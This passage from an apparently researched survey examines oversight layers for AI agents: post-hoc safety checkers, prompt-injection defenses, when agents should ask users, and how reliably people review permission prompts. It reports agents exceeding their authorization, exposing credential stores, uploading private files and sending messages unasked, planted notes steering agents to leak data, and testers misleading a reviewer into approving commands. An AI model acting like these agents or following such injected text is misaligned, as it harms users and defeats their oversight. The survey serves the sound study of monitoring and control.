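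Missing information explains only part of this poor result. In a separate test of 324 individual actions, the same guardrail labeled 79.9 percent correctly, but only half of those taken from the tasks with added hazards. People had labeled those actions using the same information the guardrail received. The guardrail therefore often misjudged the information it had, and access to more files might not have helped.

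*SCOUT* (Chen, Yu and colleagues, 2026) proposes a checker that first works out what to look for and then investigates. In the first stage, a language model without tools writes two checklists, which the paper calls rubrics. One covers whether the agent completed the task. The other lists up to eight actions that might have been unsafe, with the steps where they occurred. The model receives the agent's actions but not its reasoning, because the agent's claims about its own safety may be wrong.

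In the second stage, a model with tools works through the checklists for up to 20 turns. It can run shell commands and Python code, operate the programs on the screen, and retrieve screenshots from the agent's run. This lets it find things that a screenshot doesn't show. In one task, the user asked the agent to change the permissions of the files in a folder "and any related parent directories". The agent changed every file in the user's home directory. The safety checklist flagged this step, and the investigating model then listed the permissions of the affected files and found that any user of the machine could now read the databases where the browser and mail program store credentials.

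Chen and colleagues compared SCOUT with existing checkers on two benchmarks, using the same language model, GPT-5.6 Terra, for every checker. AutoElicit-Bench scores are F1 scores, which combine recall and precision into one number with a maximum of 100.

| What the checker uses | Unsafe runs in AutoElicit-Bench (F1) | Correct safety judgments in OS-Blind |
|---|---|---|
| Last screenshot (two checkers) | 11.1 and 17.6 | 26.4% and 23.2% |
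| All screenshots | 69.1 | 70.0% |
| Tools, but no separate checklist stage (two checkers) | 29.4 and 38.9 | 39.2% and 43.6% |
| SCOUT | 75.4 | 76.4% |

The checkers with tools but no separate checklist did much worse than the one that read every screenshot. They were designed to verify that a task was complete. Although they received the same safety criteria as SCOUT, they often failed to investigate the risky actions. In an example from the paper, an agent converted a receipt to PDF by uploading it to an outside service. A checker with tools missed the privacy risk, while SCOUT put the upload on its checklist and judged the run unsafe.

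The layer performed better when it wrote its checklist and investigated in separate stages. When Chen and colleagues had the same model do both in a single prompt, the F1 score fell from 75.4 to 53.1. With the much smaller Qwen3.5-9B, it fell from 54.5 to 12.5. GPT-5.6 Terra used an average of 1,642 reasoning tokens to write the checklists separately but only 204 in the combined version. Offering it a dummy tool during the separate checklist stage reduced the average from 1,642 to 1,099. Chen and colleagues suspect that models have learned to use tools instead of thinking, which works for many tasks but not for deciding what might be dangerous.

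SCOUT beat the checker that read every screenshot by a smaller margin, about six points on each benchmark, but used far fewer tokens. The comparison is also imperfect because a checker with tools needs a live machine, so each checker judged fresh runs of the agent. SCOUT was weakest at recognizing sabotage because it tended to rely on outcomes without examining the agent's intent.

A small test on 100 coding tasks suggests that investigation helps in coding too. When Claude Opus 4.6 was the coding agent, SCOUT had an F1 score of 43.1 for detecting unsafe runs, compared with 4.3 for a language model that only read the record. With Qwen3.5-9B as the agent, the scores were 63.2 and 34.5.

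All these results come from checks made after the agent had finished, so SCOUT is closer to an auditor than to an oversight layer. When it judged a run unsafe, the researchers reset the machine, added the explanation to the agent's instructions and let the agent start again, up to two more times. This reduced the share of unsafe final runs from 30.2 to 17.2 percent. But they could reset the machine only because the tests took place in virtual machines. In another of the paper's cases, the agent was supposed to add recipients to a payment reminder but also clicked "Send", which starting again couldn't undo outside a test.

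Chen and colleagues also tried a version that investigates each proposed action for up to five rounds before it runs, and blocks those it considers unsafe. With this version, 19.8 percent of runs were unsafe, so checking in advance may preserve most of the benefit without a reset. They call the experiment preliminary. They also give no completion rate, so some of the improvement could come from blocking useful actions.

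### Probes that change things

SCOUT's prompt instructs the investigating model to use read-only commands and not to redo, continue or fix the task. But the model's tools can run shell commands and Python code and click on the live screen, so the restriction depends largely on the model following the prompt. A mistake hardly matters in a virtual machine that the researchers will discard, but on a real computer, a wrong click on an open "Delete" dialog could cause the harm that the layer is supposed to prevent.

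It is safer to give the checker read-only tools, as Li and colleagues did. SCOUT can also operate programs, because some facts appear only in an open window. Reading isn't always harmless either, since opening a new email may mark it as read.

The layer can also run the proposed action on a copy of the system. Wu and colleagues' approver made far fewer errors of both kinds when it had the results of running a command in a sandbox. But the copy has to include everything the command might touch, and it can't show what an outside service would do with a payment or a message.

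### Evidence that goes stale

The backup of `old_runs` might exist when the layer checks and be gone when the deletion runs. *LEANGUARD* deals with part of this problem by giving each snapshot a revision, a short code computed from the data that the decision depends on. If those data change, so does the code. The system attaches a customer's confirmation to one revision and one exact action, and accepts it only once. After a customer approves a $40 refund, the agent has to ask again if the amount changes to $60 or the order changes. The policies for DTap also reject confirmations more than ten minutes old.

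The system records that an action is about to run before it calls the tool. If the connection then fails, the agent can't simply repeat a refund that may already have gone through. None of this stops another user from changing the database between the snapshot and the action. To prevent that, the database itself would have to reject actions based on an old revision.

Long investigations make the problem worse, because a fact from the first turn may be out of date by the twentieth. For `old_runs`, the layer could confirm that the backup still exists just before it releases the command, even if it has already compared every file.

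### Text that an attacker may have written

Anthropic withholds tool results from its classifier to defend against prompt injection, while OpenAI's reviewer reads them. In Anthropic's tests, a version of the classifier that received the agent's messages and tool results did worse on the company's set of real overeager actions. Anthropic thinks a shorter record is easier to read and makes the agent's own account less likely to affect the decision. Apollo Research likewise warns that too much information can degrade a monitor's performance and expose it to prompt injection.

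An evaluation by Trajectory Labs, which Anthropic commissioned, offers some evidence on the two approaches. It ran 72 prompt injection scenarios ten times each. None of the attacks succeeded against Claude models in auto mode, but 5.83 percent succeeded against GPT-5.6 Sol with Auto-review. Most of this gap probably comes from the agents rather than their reviewers. Without any reviewer, the attacks succeeded 0.09 percent of the time against the Claude models and 19.03 percent of the time against GPT-5.6 Sol. Auto-review therefore prevented more than two thirds of the attacks that would otherwise have succeeded, even though it reads tool outputs. But Trębacz and colleagues report that testers found ways to mislead it into approving commands the user hadn't approved.

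A compromise is to give the layer specific facts from a trusted source instead of whole documents. The adapter in *LEANGUARD* reads fields such as an order's owner and status, and never treats text in a tool's output as evidence. An attacker who can write a persuasive note still can't change those fields. The layer's settings need similar protection. Auto mode ignores classifier rules stored in a project's folder, because otherwise the rules in a downloaded project could give it permissions.

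These measures protect only the decision about the tool call. Some attacks in DTap aim to make the agent tell the customer something false, which requires no forbidden call. In customer service and travel, these attacks succeeded in 30.2 percent of guarded runs, compared with 41.0 percent of unguarded ones.

### Delay and expense

A look-up such as `git status` usually takes a fraction of a second, but an investigation needs a new language model call at every turn. In the version of SCOUT that checks each action in advance, an agent that used its full budget of 100 steps could trigger up to 500 rounds of checking.

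Delays can also make people less safe, because a user who turns off the oversight layer to avoid the wait loses its quick checks as well as its slow ones. OpenAI writes that users will bypass a defense that is slow, noisy or cumbersome, so it accepted somewhat lower recall in its code reviewer.

Most systems, including auto mode, limit the delay by running their slower checks only on some actions. Anthropic also offers a setting that sends almost every shell command to the classifier, including those that a user's own rules would have approved instantly, and describes this as trading latency for coverage. A layer could also limit the delay from open-ended investigation by running its fixed look-ups first and investigating further only if they leave real doubt about an action that would be hard to undo.

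## How do language-model agents decide when to ask?

Only the researcher can say what she meant by "free up some space", so an agent has to decide whether the question is worth her time. Some agents rely on the underlying language model's default behavior, some calculate the value of each question as they work, and others learn when to ask through extra training.

### Recognizing ambiguity without asking about it

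Left to their habits, language models seldom ask. Su and Cardie (2026), in *Knowing but Not Showing*, tested ten models on 1,000 factual questions, of which 575 were ambiguous. "Who played Annie?", for example, has different answers for the 1982, 1999 and 2014 versions. In one test the models had to answer the questions. In another they only had to judge whether each question was ambiguous. Six of the ten models did as follows:

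| Model | Ambiguous questions it judged ambiguous | Clear questions it judged ambiguous | Ambiguous questions it asked about when answering |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 | 75.5% | 51.8% | 0.3% |
| GPT-4o | 80.3% | 61.9% | 0.5% |
| GPT-4 | 15.0% | 5.9% | 0.5% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 54.8% | 30.4% | 2.3% |
| Claude 3.5 Haiku | 68.7% | 61.6% | 4.9% |
| Qwen2.5-14B | 69.7% | 68.2% | 1.9% |

All the models except GPT-4 recognized 55 to 80 percent of the ambiguous questions, but none asked about even 5 percent of them when answering. Su and Cardie describe this as "knowing but not showing". They suspect this happens because training rewards direct answers, but they didn't test that.

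"Knowing" may be too generous, because most of the models also called many clear questions ambiguous. Qwen2.5-14B called clear questions ambiguous almost as often as it did ambiguous ones, so its judgments were nearly useless. The models were also instructed to answer in the answering test, and they are older models. A study discussed below found that newer agents with a tool for contacting the user ask far more often.

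Giving the models relevant Wikipedia passages made most of them ask even less. Claude 3.5 Sonnet's rate of asking fell from 2.3 to 0.3 percent. The passages helped the models answer but couldn't show which version of *Annie* the user had in mind. An agent that has just looked something up may similarly be less likely to ask, even if the look-up didn't settle what the user wants.

The gap between judging and answering suggests that a system should decide whether to ask in a separate step. SCOUT, the checker that writes its checklist before it investigates, benefited from a similar separation.

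### Calculating the value of each question

The method that Dong and colleagues published in July 2026 makes this step explicit. It applies the VoI rule from earlier, with a language model supplying the numbers:

1. The model assigns a probability to each of the user's possible intents.
2. The program finds the action with the highest expected utility under those probabilities.
3. The model writes a few questions that have a fixed set of answers, such as yes or no.
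4. For each question, the model predicts how the user would answer under each intent. Weighting these predictions by the probabilities of the intents gives the chance of each answer.
5. For each possible answer, the model estimates the probabilities of the intents again, as if the user had given that answer. The program then finds the best action under the new probabilities.
6. The program averages the results, then subtracts the value of acting now and the cost of the question.

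If the best question has a positive net value, the agent asks it and repeats the process with the real answer. Otherwise it acts.

Step 5 departs from the theory. Good's theorem assumes that the new beliefs average out to the old one, but a language model that estimates probabilities afresh for each answer may produce beliefs that don't. It could therefore assign a positive value to a question that has none.

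Dong and colleagues tested the method on four tasks. In the first, the agent guesses which of 100 animals the user has in mind, for a reward of 1. In the second, it diagnoses one of 15 diseases, for a reward of 10. In the third, it sees a traveler's last five flight choices and predicts which of three new flights the traveler will prefer. In the fourth, it shops online for a user whose request leaves out details such as size and color.

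They compared VoI with agents that never ask, ask a fixed number of questions, decide for themselves when to stop, or ask until their stated confidence reaches a threshold. They tried several numbers of questions and several thresholds. The table shows the best result any of these agents achieved, so VoI is being compared with settings chosen in hindsight. The scores are rewards minus a penalty for the questions asked.

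| Task and model | VoI, cost 0.01 | Best alternative, cost 0.01 | VoI, cost 0.05 | Best alternative, cost 0.05 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Animals and diseases, GPT-4.1 | 14.14 | 14.40 | 9.07 | 8.30 |
| Animals and diseases, Gemini 2.5 Flash | 7.38 | 5.96 | 4.05 | 3.79 |
| Flights, GPT-4.1 | 0.35 | 0.32 | 0.25 | 0.22 |
| Flights, Gemini 2.5 Flash | 0.28 | 0.24 | 0.23 | 0.21 |
| Shopping, GPT-4.1 | 0.60 | 0.60 | 0.52 | 0.54 |
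| Shopping, Gemini 2.5 Flash | 0.57 | 0.57 | 0.50 | 0.51 |

The scores for animals and diseases combine ten animal games with one diagnosis, so the maximum is 20. VoI is ahead in seven of these twelve comparisons, level in two and slightly behind in three. Dong and colleagues report that VoI matched or beat the best alternative in 18 of 20 conditions, so they seem to have counted small shortfalls as matches.

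The largest reported gain for VoI is 1.36 points, from a separate test of Gemini 2.5 Flash on animals and diseases. At a cost of 0.05, VoI scored 5.01 and the best alternative scored 3.65. In the table, VoI leads by only 0.26 for the same model, task and cost, so the size of the gain is uncertain.

That separate test also shows why tuning is a nuisance. VoI needed no adjustment, but the best alternative changed with the penalty per question. It was a 90 percent confidence threshold at a penalty of 0.01, asking five questions at 0.05, and a 50 percent threshold at 0.10.

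But VoI scored clearly worse than the best alternative when the penalty per question was high. At a penalty of 0.10, it scored 1.38, compared with 2.28. At 0.20, it scored −0.96, while an agent that never asked scored 0. Since the rule allows a question only when the expected gain exceeds the penalty, the model must have overestimated how much the answers would help. Dong and colleagues found the model's probabilities reasonably well calibrated for animals but less so for diseases, where the reward is ten times as large.

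One example compares a value-of-information (VoI) rule with a 90 percent confidence threshold, using a penalty of 0.05 per question. When guessing an animal, the VoI agent stopped after eight questions with only 55 percent confidence and correctly guessed an alpaca. The threshold would have kept it asking until question 17. In a diagnosis, the VoI agent continued to question 13 and identified the right disease, although the threshold would have stopped it after nine questions with the wrong one. In this single example, the VoI rule adjusted to the stakes as intended.

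These tests gave the agent a list of candidates, such as the 15 diseases. No such list exists for a request like "free up some space", so the agent has to come up with the possibilities itself.

### Acting first and being corrected

REVOIR, which Nguyen-Hien and colleagues proposed in September 2026, has the language model write its own list of possible interpretations of a request. In their question-answering test, the model proposes five interpretations and scores each from 0 to 10 for how well it fits the conversation. The program scales the scores to add up to one and uses them as its belief about which interpretation is correct. After each user message, the model can drop unlikely interpretations and add new ones.

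REVOIR then estimates the value of asking by writing several questions, simulating the user's answer under each interpretation, and estimating how good its response would be after each answer. It estimates the value of acting as how good its response would be now, plus the value of trying again if the user can reply with a correction.

Suppose there is a 60 percent chance that the researcher wants the agent to delete only temporary files, and a 40 percent chance that she also wants it to clear out old downloads. Doing what she wants is worth 1, doing the wrong thing is worth 0, and each reply she has to give subtracts 0.1. If the agent asks first, it always learns the answer, so asking is worth 0.9. Deleting the temporary files without asking is worth 0.6 if the task ends there, so the agent should ask.

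Now suppose the user can correct the agent. There is a 60 percent chance that the agent is right the first time and a 40 percent chance that she has to reply, after which it finishes the job. Acting is then worth 0.6 + 0.4 × 0.9, or 0.96, which is better than asking because she has to reply only if the agent guessed wrong.

This reasoning works only when a correction can still help. If the agent started with the broader interpretation and permanently deleted `old_runs`, the researcher's reply would come too late. REVOIR can account for the harm of a wrong action, but someone has to supply a number for that harm.

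Nguyen-Hien and colleagues tested REVOIR on ambiguous factual questions. A second language model played the user, with instructions describing what the user meant. A third model scored the final answers from 0 to 1. The table shows results for a small model, Llama-3.1-8B. "Contacts" are the agent's questions plus the user's corrections.

| Method | Questions, no corrections allowed | Score | Contacts, corrections allowed | Score |
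|---|---|---|---|---|
| Answer directly | 0 | 0.495 | 0 | 0.495 |
| Let the model decide (ReAct) | 3.8 | 0.541 | 5.1 | 0.568 |
| Ask until uncertainty is low | 3.9 | 0.522 | 11.9 | 0.541 |
| Information gain minus cost | 2.0 | 0.526 | 3.6 | 0.560 |
| REVOIR | 1.9 | 0.537 | 2.2 | 0.564 |
| Rephrase the correct answer | 0 | 0.619 | 0 | 0.619 |

ReAct is a common prompt that has a model alternate between reasoning and acting. With a small model, ReAct scored about as well as REVOIR but needed roughly twice as many contacts. With two stronger models, Llama-3.1-70B and GPT-5.4-mini, REVOIR also gave better answers than ReAct. Two methods based on uncertainty came close to REVOIR when corrections weren't allowed, but with GPT-5.4-mini they asked 1.3 to 2.8 times as many questions.

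REVOIR was also the only method to ask fewer questions when the user could correct it. Its average fell from 1.9 to 1.0, while ReAct's rose from 3.8 to 4.5. The "cost" in this test was a penalty that applied only when messages exceeded a word limit. REVOIR's total number of contacts also fell under all but the tightest limit.

Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite did better by answering directly, with some reasoning, than with any of the methods that involved asking. When asked who played Santa in *Miracle on 34th Street*, it listed the actors from several versions. The scoring didn't penalize long answers, so covering every interpretation worked as well as finding the right one. An agent deciding whether to delete a folder can't cover both possibilities this way.

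Most tests of when to ask use simulated users in place of people, so it matters how realistic they are. Nguyen-Hien and colleagues had people read logged conversations and judge whether the final answer would have satisfied them. Their judgments matched the simulated user's in 72 of 89 cases. People accepted 64 of the 71 answers that the simulated user had accepted, but also 10 of the 18 it had rejected. The simulated user was stricter than people, which probably led to more corrections than real users would make. However, these people were only reading conversations and were not being interrupted during their own work.

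### Asking before cooking

The second test of REVOIR uses a simulated household, where an agent prepares meals for a user whose preferences it can't see. The user might want non-dairy milk, for example, or drinks before the food. The score is the percentage of these preferences that the agent satisfies.

REVOIR satisfied 56 to 59 percent with about two questions per task. A model that other researchers had fine-tuned for this benchmark satisfied about 44 percent with nearly ten. REVOIR also had to ask all its questions before it started cooking, while the fine-tuned model could ask while cooking.

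Better questions explain only part of this lead. An agent that asked at every opportunity, about 22 questions, satisfied only 51 to 52 percent. REVOIR had less information from the user, so it must have made better use of what it had, partly because its prompt included examples of other users' preferences. Without those examples, it satisfied 50 to 52 percent, which is still better than the fine-tuned model and about the same as always asking, with an eleventh of the questions.

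Even an agent that knew all the preferences satisfied only 65.5 percent of them, so most of REVOIR's failures probably came from errors in carrying out the task rather than from missing information about the user.

### Training a model to ask

The alternative to calculating the value of each question is to train the model to ask at the right moments. *When and How Should an Agent Clarify?* (Li, Wu and Meng, 2026) presents CIGAsk, a reinforcement learning method for doing this. The model makes five attempts at each query, and in each attempt it can ask up to three questions before it answers. A simulated user who knows the intended meaning replies. Training then makes the more successful attempts more likely.

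The reward has three parts. The first is the accuracy of the final answer. The second, called *counterfactual information gain*, measures how much the user's reply helped:

gain = log P(correct answer, given the conversation with the reply) − log P(correct answer, given the same conversation without the reply).

A frozen copy of the model supplies the probability of the correct answer before and after the reply. If the reply raises that probability from 10 to 40 percent, the gain is log 4, or about 1.39. The program multiplies the gain by 0.3, so the reward for the question is about 0.42. A vague question such as "Could you provide more context?" tends to get a reply that barely changes the probability, so its reward is close to zero.

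The third part teaches the model when to ask. The model gains 0.3 for asking about an ambiguous query and loses 0.3 for not asking. It also loses 0.3 for asking about a clear query, and gets nothing extra for answering one directly. This requires training data in which someone has already labeled the ambiguous queries.

The main test used PACIFIC, a dataset of questions about tables and text in financial reports. One query asks for a company's "operating loss carryforward amount" when the table has figures for both 2018 and 2019. CIGAsk's model asked which period the user meant and then gave the right figure. These are the results for Qwen2.5-7B, with answer scores out of 100:

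| Method | Answer score | Asked about ambiguous queries | Asked about clear queries |
|---|---|---|---|
| Answer directly | 31.2 | 0% | 0% |
| Always ask first | 17.7 | 100% | 100% |
| Let the model decide (ReAct) | 48.1 | 32.9% | 41.0% |
| Training on example dialogues only | 58.1 | 0% | 0% |
| CIGAsk without the information gain reward | 74.4 | 76.3% | 16.7% |
| CIGAsk without the ambiguity reward | 73.6 | 17.1% | 3.6% |
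| CIGAsk | 79.5 | 87.3% | 26.0% |

With ReAct prompting, the model asked more often about clear queries than ambiguous ones, so prompting alone didn't help it judge when to ask. The ambiguity reward most affected how often the model asked, while the information gain reward mostly improved what it asked. The answer score fell to 60.7 when the researchers replaced the frozen copy that scores the replies with the current model, which then scored its own questions.

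CIGAsk still asks many needless questions. It asked about 26 percent of the clear queries in PACIFIC, and because only about 16 percent of all the queries are ambiguous, roughly three in five of those it asked about needed no question.

The training data may also affect when the model learns to ask. It asked for clarification on only 9.4 percent of NQ Open, a set of general questions it hadn't trained on. Li, Wu and Meng take this as a sign that it doesn't ask too much. But Su and Cardie cite earlier work which found that more than half of the questions in Natural Questions, the source of NQ Open, are underspecified. The model may have failed to recognize kinds of ambiguity that it hadn't met in financial tables. The method worked well on two other datasets, but only after the researchers trained a new model on each.

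### Calculation compared with training

Nobody has tested REVOIR and CIGAsk side by side, and their scores come from different models and tasks. Nguyen-Hien and colleagues fine-tuned a model for their question-answering test, and it scored 0.451 when it couldn't receive corrections, worse than answering directly. They suspect that it was rewarded for the wrong thing and trained on too little data. CIGAsk's results suggest that a better reward can avoid this failure, so the comparison by Nguyen-Hien and colleagues is weak evidence about training in general.

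The two methods differ more clearly in how much computation they need. Training the larger CIGAsk model took about 22 hours on eight high-end processors, but afterward the model can decide whether to ask without simulating any replies. REVOIR needs no training but uses more computation on every request. With Llama-3.1-8B, it used between 10,600 and 21,500 tokens per conversation, compared with 2,600 for ReAct. The extra tokens would add up quickly for an agent that takes hundreds of steps, unless it ran REVOIR's calculation only on the doubtful steps.

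Calculation also makes it easier to change the stakes. If someone decides that Jonas's measurements are worth 1,000 units instead of 100, they can enter the new number, and the next decision will use it. CIGAsk's rewards treat every ambiguous query alike, so they don't train its model to ask more readily about a deletion than about a date. But a model can be trained to adjust how often it asks based on a stated cost, as in SGP, which Li, Wu and Meng compare with their own method.

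But inaccurate numbers make the calculation unreliable, as the losses showed when the penalty for asking was high. Both methods also look only one question ahead, so they have the same weakness as the one-step rule.

### Whether to rely on the agent to ask

An oversight layer could leave questions to the agent if the agent reliably asked before overstepping its authority. Zhang, Li and colleagues (2026) tested whether agents do this in *Act on Your Behalf, Beyond Your Authorization*. They collected 44 documented cases in which an agent had done more than its user authorized and turned them into 286 tasks, each with a list of unauthorized actions. In one task, the user wants help with a programming error and suggests looking at a forum. The agent may read the forum but not post there from the user's account.

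The researchers ran every task with four models, each at two levels of reasoning effort and in three software frameworks, totaling 6,864 runs. The test environment did not block unauthorized actions, and the agent could always finish the task without them. The agent could also contact a simulated user, who refused any unauthorized action it proposed but never volunteered a warning.

Agents exceeded their authority in 19.2 percent of runs, with rates from 10.5 to 26.6 percent across the 24 combinations of model, effort and framework. A language model judged the runs and agreed with a human annotator on 97 of 100. The researchers built each task around something that might tempt or confuse an agent, such as a vague instruction or a planted command, so the figure doesn't show how often agents overstep in ordinary tasks.

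In 31.8 percent of runs, the agent contacted the user before finishing the task. It overstepped in 14.0 percent of those runs and in 21.6 percent of the others. Zhang and colleagues call this an association. Asking may have prevented some of the oversteps, but a model that asks may also be more careful in other ways.

The agent overstepped in 1,315 runs. In 1,002 of them, it never contacted the user, and in another 214, it did so only after its first unauthorized action. So in 92 percent of these runs, an oversight layer that relied on the agent's questions would have had no warning before the agent overstepped.

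More reasoning is not a dependable remedy. Nguyen-Hien and colleagues found that ordinary reasoning models asked fewer questions as their reasoning effort rose. With GPT-5.4-mini, any setting above "low" led to very few. They think the models spent the extra reasoning on improving the answer and not on whether they had understood the request. In the tests by Zhang and colleagues, however, three of the four models asked more at high effort:

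| Model | Asked, low effort | Asked, high effort | Overstepped, low effort | Overstepped, high effort |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 36% | 51% | 17.0% | 13.9% |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 40% | 51% | 16.2% | 19.6% |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 9% | 8% | 19.7% | 19.6% |
| GLM 5.3 | 26% | 34% | 24.1% | 23.2% |

The two studies used different models and different tasks, so either could explain the disagreement. A model answering a trivia question may treat a guess as good enough, while an agent with a tool for contacting the user has a visible alternative to guessing. Asking more often didn't always help, since Claude Sonnet 5 asked more at high effort and also overstepped more. Some of its questions presumably concerned other parts of the task or came too late.

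Agents did not become much more careful when overstepping would do harm. Zhang and colleagues compared 91 pairs of tasks that differed mainly in whether the unauthorized action would directly damage someone's safety or privacy. Agents overstepped in 17.9 percent of runs when it would and 20.8 percent when it would not, a difference that could be due to chance. A sound value-of-information calculation would produce a larger gap, because asking is more valuable when acting without an answer could do harm.

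A separate layer doesn't depend on the agent's doubts, but it still needs a rule for when to ask. A rule triggered only by dangerous actions would miss many oversteps. In this study, more than a third of them (481 of 1,315) came from tasks in which the unauthorized action did no direct harm. For example, a typical action filter wouldn't stop an agent from archiving a few e-mails when its user wanted only suggestions.

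## How much is a person's answer worth?

In the earlier calculation, a reliable answer from Jonas was worth 0.9 to the layer, nearly as much as a perfect check. That figure depends on him reading the question, understanding it and knowing the answer. But many questions from coding agents are permission prompts, which show a command for a person to approve or reject. People often approve these without noticing that the command is dangerous.

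### How often people notice danger

Anthropic measured this in a study published in August 2026. It hired 1,053 professional testers through a research vendor for a coding study. They worked in a purpose-built environment and knew they were being evaluated, but not on which behavior. Partway through each session, a clearly dangerous command replaced the text of one permission prompt. Only the text changed, so approving the prompt did no damage.

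The testers refused the dangerous command in 143 of 1,053 sessions, or 13.6 percent. The classifier in auto mode blocked 937 of the same commands, or 89 percent. The testers refused about 17 percent of the dangerous commands that came early in a session, but only about 5 percent of those that came after 50 or more prompts. The classifier's rate stayed the same.

The testers would have added little as a second check. They refused only 6 of the 116 commands that the classifier allowed. If a command had needed approval from both, the detection rate would have risen from 89.0 to 89.6 percent. A person who saw only a few doubtful commands might do better, but the study didn't test that.

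The test setting makes these figures hard to apply to ordinary work. The testers weren't risking their own code and may have assumed that nothing in a test environment could do harm. A developer protecting a real project might read more carefully, or might be too absorbed in the work to read at all. Fatigue may not be the only cause of the decline after 50 prompts, because testers who click quickly get through more prompts.

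Anthropic also has a commercial interest in the result, which it published to explain why it was making auto mode the default. It didn't report how many harmless commands the testers and the classifier refused in the study, so the comparison covers only one kind of error. Clearly dangerous commands are the easiest for a classifier to recognize, and an early version of auto mode missed most of the unsafe actions on the deliberately ambiguous requests that Ji and colleagues used. Willison (2026) accepts that constant approval requests don't produce safe behavior, but points out that the classifier still let 11 percent of the commands through.

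Anthropic found a smaller gap in real sessions from May and June 2026 that its safety systems had flagged for review. A model graded the harm in each session. Serious harm that the user hadn't explicitly asked for, such as deleting rows from a production database, appeared in 6.3 percent of sessions with manual approval and 2.4 percent of sessions in auto mode. Users chose their own mode, though, so the two groups may have differed in other ways.

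People did better in two smaller studies. Yan (2026), in *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?*, asked 113 US residents from outside the software industry to supervise an agent through a simulated day. Seven of the agent's 18 actions went beyond the assigned task. The 34 participants who had to allow or deny every action blocked 59.6 percent of those overreaching actions, although 12 of them let the agent permanently delete an old work timesheet. Hossain, Shayoni and colleagues (2026), in *When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow*, gave 80 volunteers 12 requests each. The 20 who saw a conventional approval prompt refused 45 percent of the malicious requests.

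Half of the requests in the study by Hossain and colleagues were malicious, and more than a third of the actions in Yan's study went too far. Participants who keep seeing bad requests have a reason to keep looking for them. Anthropic's testers saw one planted command in a whole session, which is closer to the rate in ordinary work.

### Pricing an inattentive reviewer

We can put these detection rates into the folder example, where deleting unneeded data gains 1, deleting needed data loses 100 and blocking is worth 0. Suppose the probability p that the data are needed is 0.05, and a reviewer refuses 13.6 percent of harmful deletions and 3 percent of harmless ones. The 3 percent is an assumption, taken from the share of all permission prompts that Claude Code users reject. If the layer does whatever the reviewer says, the expected value is

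0.95 × 0.97 × 1 − 0.05 × 0.864 × 100 ≈ −3.4.

That is worse than blocking without asking. The reviewer's approval lowers p only from 5 to about 4.5 percent, and deletion makes sense only if p is below about 1 percent. The layer should therefore block the deletion whatever the reviewer says, so the answer is worth 0.

| Who answers | Harmful deletions refused | p after an approval | Value of following the answer | Value of information |
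|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tester after 50 prompts | 5% | 4.9% | −3.8 | 0 |
| Average tester | 13.6% | 4.5% | −3.4 | 0 |
| Tester early in a session | 17% | 4.3% | −3.2 | 0 |
| Check as good as the classifier | 89% | 0.6% | 0.37 | 0.37 |

If a reviewer still refused 3 percent of harmless deletions, they would have to catch about 82 percent of harmful ones for an approval to be worth anything here. Neither of the smaller studies found people that reliable.

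An inattentive reviewer's answer can still change the layer's decision if that decision is already close. For the average tester, this happens when p is between about 0.2 and 1.1 percent. Even at the best point in that range, the answer is worth only about 0.1, less than the 0.3 deducted earlier for interrupting Jonas at a convenient time. After 50 prompts, a refusal is also weak evidence of danger, because a tester then refuses 5 percent of dangerous commands and 3 percent of harmless ones.

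The quality of a query matters as well as its timing. A layer can ask at the right moment and still gain nothing if the person approves nearly everything.

These figures don't apply to every question, though. Anthropic's testers had to spot danger in a command that the classifier could read just as well. But Jonas knows whether he still wants his measurements, and the layer can't find that out by reading the command more carefully.

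### Permission prompts compared with plans

Claude Code users respond differently to different questions. They approve 97 percent of permission prompts but reject 39 percent of the plans that the agent presents before starting work.

A high approval rate doesn't prove carelessness. If one command in a thousand were dangerous, a perfect reviewer would approve 99.9 percent of them. Rejecting a plan doesn't prove that the user found a mistake either, since they may prefer another approach. But the rejection rate does show that many users read plans and have opinions about them. This is probably because a plan describes the work in ordinary language, and the user is best placed to judge whether it is what they want.

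When Claude Code itself decides to stop, it usually needs something that the user has. In February 2026, Anthropic published an analysis of 500,000 completed turns, with a model sorting the reasons for stopping. The most common were:

- to offer a choice between approaches (35 percent)
- to gather diagnostic information or test results (21 percent)
- to clarify a vague or incomplete request (13 percent)
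- to ask for missing credentials or access (12 percent)
- to get approval before acting (11 percent)

Claude Code stops to ask for clarification more often than users interrupt it, and the gap widens as tasks become more complex. Users most often interrupted to supply missing technical context or corrections (32 percent of interruptions).

Users also change how they supervise the agent as they gain experience. New users let it run without any approvals in about 20 percent of sessions, while those with around 750 sessions do so in more than 40 percent. Over the same period, the share of turns that users interrupt rises from about 5 to 9 percent. Anthropic takes this as a sign of active monitoring. It may be, but an interruption stops a harmful action only if the user notices in time, which could happen during a long code refactoring but not during a deletion that takes a second.

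Anthropic reports that 62 percent of users have at some point either turned off permission checks or clicked "don't ask again" for shell commands, and that a quarter of interactive sessions start with the checks off. If an oversight layer shows users too many poor questions, they may therefore turn the questions off and miss a good one.

### Making a question answerable

A question is easier to answer well if it offers a specific choice. "Allow this command?" permits only yes or no, and a "no" could mean that the researcher objects to deleting `old_runs` with this command or to touching Jonas's files at all. Salerno, Gao and colleagues (2026), in *Let the Agent Do It?*, interviewed 18 software practitioners and surveyed 115 about permission requests. They recommend that tools let users say whether they are refusing one action or ruling out an entire approach. Otherwise the agent may try a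 different command for the same deletion.

Some systems accept more than a yes or no. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) describes an option in Amazon's Bedrock Agents that returns control to a person, who can change the details of a proposed action or add context before it runs. For the folder, the layer could ask whether to compress `old_runs`, move it to an archive or leave it alone. The agent would then also learn from the answer what to do next.

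The question should also show what the action will do. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026), which analyzes 290 reports about agents and file systems, links 31 of them to prompts that showed a command but not its effect on files. One example is `python3 setup.py`, which looks routine but runs whatever code the script contains.

Hossain and colleagues tested how much evidence helps. In one scenario, a user wants an agent to reconcile supplier invoices and send an outside auditor "summary totals only". A planted note leads the agent to copy the raw invoice rows into a file called `report.csv`. Several steps later, the agent asks permission to send `report.csv` to the auditor. The recipient is approved and the file name looks harmless, so only someone who knows how the agent made the file can see the problem.

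Each group of 20 volunteers used a different interface. The simplest showed a short description of the action. Another added the action's exact details, and a third also showed the user's original instructions and a log of every earlier step. The last gave the same facts as the log but connected them in one statement that the attachment came from raw invoice rows and the agent was about to send it to the auditor. The final column applies each group's error rates to `old_runs` at p = 0.05.

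| What the reviewer saw | Malicious requests approved | Harmless requests approved | Median time | Value of following the answer |
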